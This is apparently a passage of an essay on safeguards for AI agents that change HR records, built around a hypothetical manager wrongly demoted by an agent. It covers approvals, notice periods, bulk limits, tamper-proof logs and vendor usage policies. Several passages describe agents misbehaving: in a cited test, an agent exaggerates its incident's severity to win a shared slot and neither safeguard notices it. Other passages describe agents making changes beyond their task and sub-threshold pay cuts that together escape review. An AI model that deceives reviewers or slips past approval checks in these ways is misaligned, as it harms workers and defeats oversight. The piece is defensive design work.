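The agent could still change Nadia's directory title to "Senior Technician". She would lose no pay, but 600 colleagues could see what looks like a demotion. The company could prevent this by allowing only titles that match a worker's existing job profile. It also has to check whether other software, such as the purchasing system, reads the title field.

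Agents often work with the permissions of whoever is using them, as Workday's does. An HR manager who can change anyone's job therefore gives the agent that power with every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that the company can grant it less access than its user has. They also recommend separating the "Reader" role from the "Actuator" role, which carries out changes.

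Kanchi argues that organisations can't realistically match permissions to individual tasks, because assignments change by the hour and permissions change slowly. That is convincing for the shared computing systems in the study. Permissions seem easier to set for personnel records, since relatively few fields control pay, status, job and access, and those fields rarely change. An employer could set one rule that bars agents from writing to those fields, and wouldn't have to revise it for every request.

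Such a bar still wouldn't stop every kind of harm. In one of Kanchi's tests, two agents each had a security incident to resolve and needed the same limited slot. A fixed permission check and a second model that reviewed actions in advance each blocked every attempt to tamper with the other agent's incident. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from more than a third of trials to at most one in 40. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and neither safeguard detected this. Similarly, an agent with no access to Nadia's pay might write "no current team" in a notes field, and a person might demote her because of it.

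### A second person and an exact approval

If the company lets the agent propose job changes, separation of duties requires someone else to approve them. NIST lists separation of duties as a separate control and also describes a stricter version, dual authorisation, in which an action goes ahead only after two authorised people approve it. The HR manager and the agent should count as one party because the manager's request produced the proposal. Nadia's director could be the second party.

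A second agent would be a weak substitute, because it would read the same chart and also find that nobody reports to Nadia. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

The order of the changes matters too. If Tom becomes Nadia's manager first, the software may send her demotion to Tom for approval, even though he stands to gain her job. The company can avoid this by assigning all the approvers before any change in the batch takes effect.

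An approver also needs to know exactly what they are approving. Someone who agrees to "title corrections and related updates" may have no idea that these include an £8,000 pay cut. The approval can be tied to the precise change in four steps:

1. The personnel system, rather than the agent, lists the old and new value of everything the change affects, including pay and access.
2. When the director approves, the system stores a fingerprint of the change, a short code calculated from those exact values.
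3. Just before it updates the record, the system recalculates the fingerprint and checks that the record still holds the old values.
4. If anything differs, the approval lapses and the change goes back to the director.

The agent then can't obtain approval for a salary of £48,000 and enter £44,000. If Nadia gets a pay rise between the approval and the update, the old values no longer match and the demotion stops. The six agencies' guidance recommends most parts of this procedure, although it doesn't describe the procedure for personnel records. The agencies recommend that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature and that systems recheck permission at every use, since an attacker can exploit an old approval. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

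Nadia can still lose her job as manager even if all of this works perfectly. The director sees that her salary will fall from £52,000 to £44,000, opens the organisation chart, finds no team under her name and approves the change. The director would have to look outside the record to catch the mistake, most obviously by asking Nadia.

### Time to object

A delay gives Nadia a chance to answer even if the director never calls. The approved change takes effect only after, say, ten working days, and the system tells her at once what will change, why, and who to contact. She can then explain that her team is still listed under Tom, which nobody who had seen the proposal knew.

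NIST's catalogue includes an optional control for notifying people at their next login about certain changes to their account. A warning before the change would be more useful. The software also has to reject effective dates in the past, because backdating would defeat the delay before a change takes effect. If an employee is on holiday and doesn't reply to the warning, the company shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

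### Limits on bulk changes

Renaming a department puts many people's accounts at risk at once. Companies commonly manage staff accounts with Microsoft Entra, which has a tool that copies accounts from a company's own directory to Microsoft's online one. Microsoft warns that renaming a unit in the company's directory can unexpectedly delete many accounts, because the accounts in that unit are no longer in the group the tool copies.

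By default, if the tool is about to delete more than 500 accounts, it deletes none of them and emails an administrator. This default would not protect the 30 people in Maintenance, and in a company of 600 it would let the tool delete most accounts. Microsoft advises customers to set a limit that suits their size, and a limit of ten would stop this change.

A related Microsoft safeguard limits how many accounts in other applications can be disabled or deleted in one cycle. If a job exceeds the limit, it goes into quarantine until an administrator allows or rejects it. Because the count restarts each cycle, software with a limit of ten and a 40-minute cycle could disable 360 accounts in a day without pausing. A company using this safeguard therefore also needs a daily limit, and probably a monthly one.

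A bulk limit wouldn't catch Nadia's demotion because it affects only one person. These limits also count accounts rather than jobs, so if a faulty edit marked all 30 maintenance workers as terminated, Entra might keep their logins open while payroll stopped paying them. The personnel system needs its own limits on terminations, pay cuts and job changes.

### Logs and a tested reversal

A log can show how the demotion happened, though it can't stop it. It should record the HR manager's exact request, the records the agent read, the old and new values, each approval, and every order sent to other systems. It should also distinguish the agent's actions from the manager's. If both use the same account, an investigator may conclude that the manager chose to demote Nadia.

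The agent must not be able to edit this history. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete a log wait for a person's approval. Kanchi's experiments used hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. The log should also record blocked attempts. If the agent tried three times to change Nadia's job profile before it edited her title, someone should find out why.

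Changing her title back to "Maintenance Manager" in the record does not fully reverse the demotion. Her pay, purchasing authority, access and the approval route for her team may all need correcting too, and some of these systems may not pick up the change to the record. Restoring her accounts without correcting the record may also fail, as in Ibrahim Diallo's case.

The company can find such gaps by testing a reversal in advance. It creates a fictional employee in a test copy of its systems, demotes her, runs a payroll, reverses the change and compares every connected record with its starting value. The test data should be realistic in size and complexity, since Yue's agent behaved well on a small inbox. Some reversals also have deadlines. For example, administrators can restore many deleted Entra accounts, with their memberships and permissions, but only within 30 days.

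### When access has to stop at once

Ten days' notice makes no sense if someone is stealing data. If Nadia's account starts copying suppliers' bank details at three in the morning, either she is doing it or a thief has her password. In both cases, the software should lock the account immediately.

A NIST control requires an organisation to disable the accounts of high-risk people within a set time after it discovers the risk. It covers anyone who seems likely to misuse their access and anyone through whom an attacker will cause harm, so the person may be innocent. The control calls for close coordination among system administrators, legal staff, HR managers and the officials who authorise access, but it doesn't mention pay.

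The employer should therefore store access and employment status separately in the personnel system, so that a security program can switch off an employee's access without changing her employment status. If the only way to lock Nadia out is to mark her as terminated, an urgent security measure will also stop her pay. With separate fields, she remains employed on full pay while someone investigates. At her salary, a paid suspension costs about £200 per working day, which is small compared with the possible loss from fraud.

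A person should review the lock within hours. It would be dangerous for the lock to end by itself, as automatic lockouts after failed logins usually do, because a thief could wait for it to end. If the deadline passes without a review, the case should go to someone more senior. Nadia also needs a way to see her payslip and reach HR without her work account. The emergency power should have its own bulk limit, because an attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise use it to lock out the security team.

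If the investigation suggests that Nadia took the data, dismissing her is a separate decision. It should go through the ordinary process, with a hearing and a second approver, because the urgent danger ended when the account closed.

### What reversal cannot repair

If every safeguard failed and Nadia's demotion took effect, her gross pay would fall by £667 a month. If the company found the error after two months, it could pay her the missing £1,333. But if she had missed a rent payment in the meantime, the back pay would not cancel the late fee or remove the missed payment from her landlord's records. The company could reimburse the fee and write to the landlord, but the landlord would not have to change the records.

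Immigration status can be harder to restore. Some work visas depend on a particular job or a minimum salary, so a mistaken demotion can put the worker in breach of the visa's conditions. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who is dismissed generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. If the employer takes three months to admit its mistake and offer the job back, the worker may no longer be legally allowed to do it.

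A reputation is hard to repair because the employer doesn't control what people remember. Nadia's team may have spent two months believing she had failed at something. The company should tell everyone who heard about the demotion that it was an error, unless she would rather not bring it up again.

Interim pay prevents some of this harm. If Nadia disputes the demotion, the company keeps paying her old salary until someone decides the case. Over six weeks, the difference is about £923. Without interim pay, Nadia has to cover that shortfall even if she is right. If she is wrong, interim pay leaves the company with the loss, but it can absorb £923 far more easily than she can. The company should agree not to reclaim the money unless she was dishonest, or workers may be afraid to accept it. Money the company already owes should go out the same day, because the next payroll run could be weeks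 away.

Someone has to correct the error everywhere it had an effect, including in pension contributions, benefits and any letter to a lender or visa office. The correction should keep Nadia's original start date, so that her records don't show her as a new employee. Someone also has to move her four staff back under her name and delete any note in which the agent stored the conclusion that she has no team. Otherwise the agent could demote her again the next time someone asks it to tidy the chart.

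The demoted employee needs a named person to appeal to, not a shared mailbox, and a phone number she can use if she is locked out of her account. That person should be able to halt the change, order an emergency payment and see the log, and should not be the director who approved the demotion. It would also help to set a deadline for a reply and to pass the case to someone else if the contact is away.

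### The AI companies' rules

The companies that build the models also restrict how employers may use them. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November. The table compares these policies with Workday's documentation of its agent.

| | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) | Workday's agent |
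|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Promotion, demotion, shifts, hours, pay, evaluation, discipline, suspension and termination | High-stakes actions that materially affect someone, in areas including employment | Job changes, payroll requests, time entries and leave, with no tool for dismissal |
| Review | A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation | "Human review", without further detail | Depends on how the employer sets up each process |
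| Timing | Before anyone uses the recommendation to implement a decision | Not specified | Before the change, where the employer requires approval |
| Telling the worker that AI was involved | Required | No specific duty for these decisions | Not part of the documented tools |

Anthropic's August 2025 update applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The new version applies to anyone who uses its products for these recommendations, so it would clearly cover Nadia's demotion. A qualified person would have to review the proposal first, and her employer would have to tell her that AI had produced it.

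The policy is stricter than many employers may expect. Anthropic lets decisions that wholly favour the person go ahead without review in areas such as insurance claims and public benefits, but not in employment. A pay rise therefore needs a reviewer, and apparently a weekly rota does too. An agent like Luna running on one of Anthropic's models could no longer set shifts by itself unless it was only applying a fixed rule.

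That exception for fixed rules, and another for carrying out a decision that a person has already made, could become loopholes. If the director decides to demote Nadia and asks an agent to enter the change, the review requirement reasonably doesn't apply. But the HR manager might also say that the agent only applied a rule that managers must have staff, even though nobody had decided to apply that rule to Nadia. Anthropic's employment list doesn't include removing someone's access or refusing leave, though either could count as discipline in some cases.

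OpenAI's wording suits agents well because it covers actions and other steps, so a company can't easily avoid it by calling the output a draft. But it leaves more room for argument over which effects are material. An £8,000 pay cut certainly affects someone materially, while an early finish that costs a shop worker $8 may not.

Both companies say they monitor use of their models and may cut off customers who break the rules. But they usually can't see whether a director read a proposal before approving it, because the approval happens in someone else's software. Nadia isn't a party to the contract, so she probably can't enforce it. The personnel system can block a job change that lacks a second approval, but only if the employer has switched that requirement on. Before buying a system, an employer could ask the vendor which approvals an administrator can switch off, and who finds out when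 that happens.

Government standards for agents are still being developed. NIST plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt the SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI. The name follows an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 20 October the project page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

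### What the safeguards cost

The most visible drawback is delay. If Nadia had stopped managing anyone and the company was right to move her, keeping her on her old salary for ten working days would cost about £308. That is a small amount to pay for protection against a wrongful demotion. Delay can also hurt workers when a promotion or a correction waits in the same queue. The employer can let changes that only benefit the worker take effect sooner, or backdate them.

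Reviewers' time costs more. Suppose the company makes 300 serious changes a year, and each takes an approver half an hour, including a call to the worker. That comes to 150 hours a year, or about three hours a week. If the agent also sent 37 spelling corrections a week for approval, at two minutes each, they would add 64 hours a year, and the approver would soon get used to clicking "approve". Leaving harmless edits to the software saves the reviewer's attention for cases like Nadia's.

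But a series of changes that each fall below the threshold for review can add up to a large one. Suppose the company lets software make pay changes of less than 2% without approval. Nadia's demotion would cut her salary by 15%, so it goes to the director. Nine successive cuts of 1.9% would take her from £52,000 to about £43,750, slightly below the salary in the original proposal, and none of them would need approval. This could happen without the agent trying to evade the rule, since it might just apply a small adjustment every month.

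The fix is to compare each new value with the last one a person approved. The first cut of 1.9% passes, but the second brings the total to about 3.8% and goes to the director. The total should cover every agent and every field for that worker, so that cuts in pay, hours and allowances are added together. Some harmless changes will then go to a reviewer because of earlier ones, which adds to the workload. An employer that finds this too expensive can narrow the fields the agent may edit, but its staff will have to do more of the tidying by hand.
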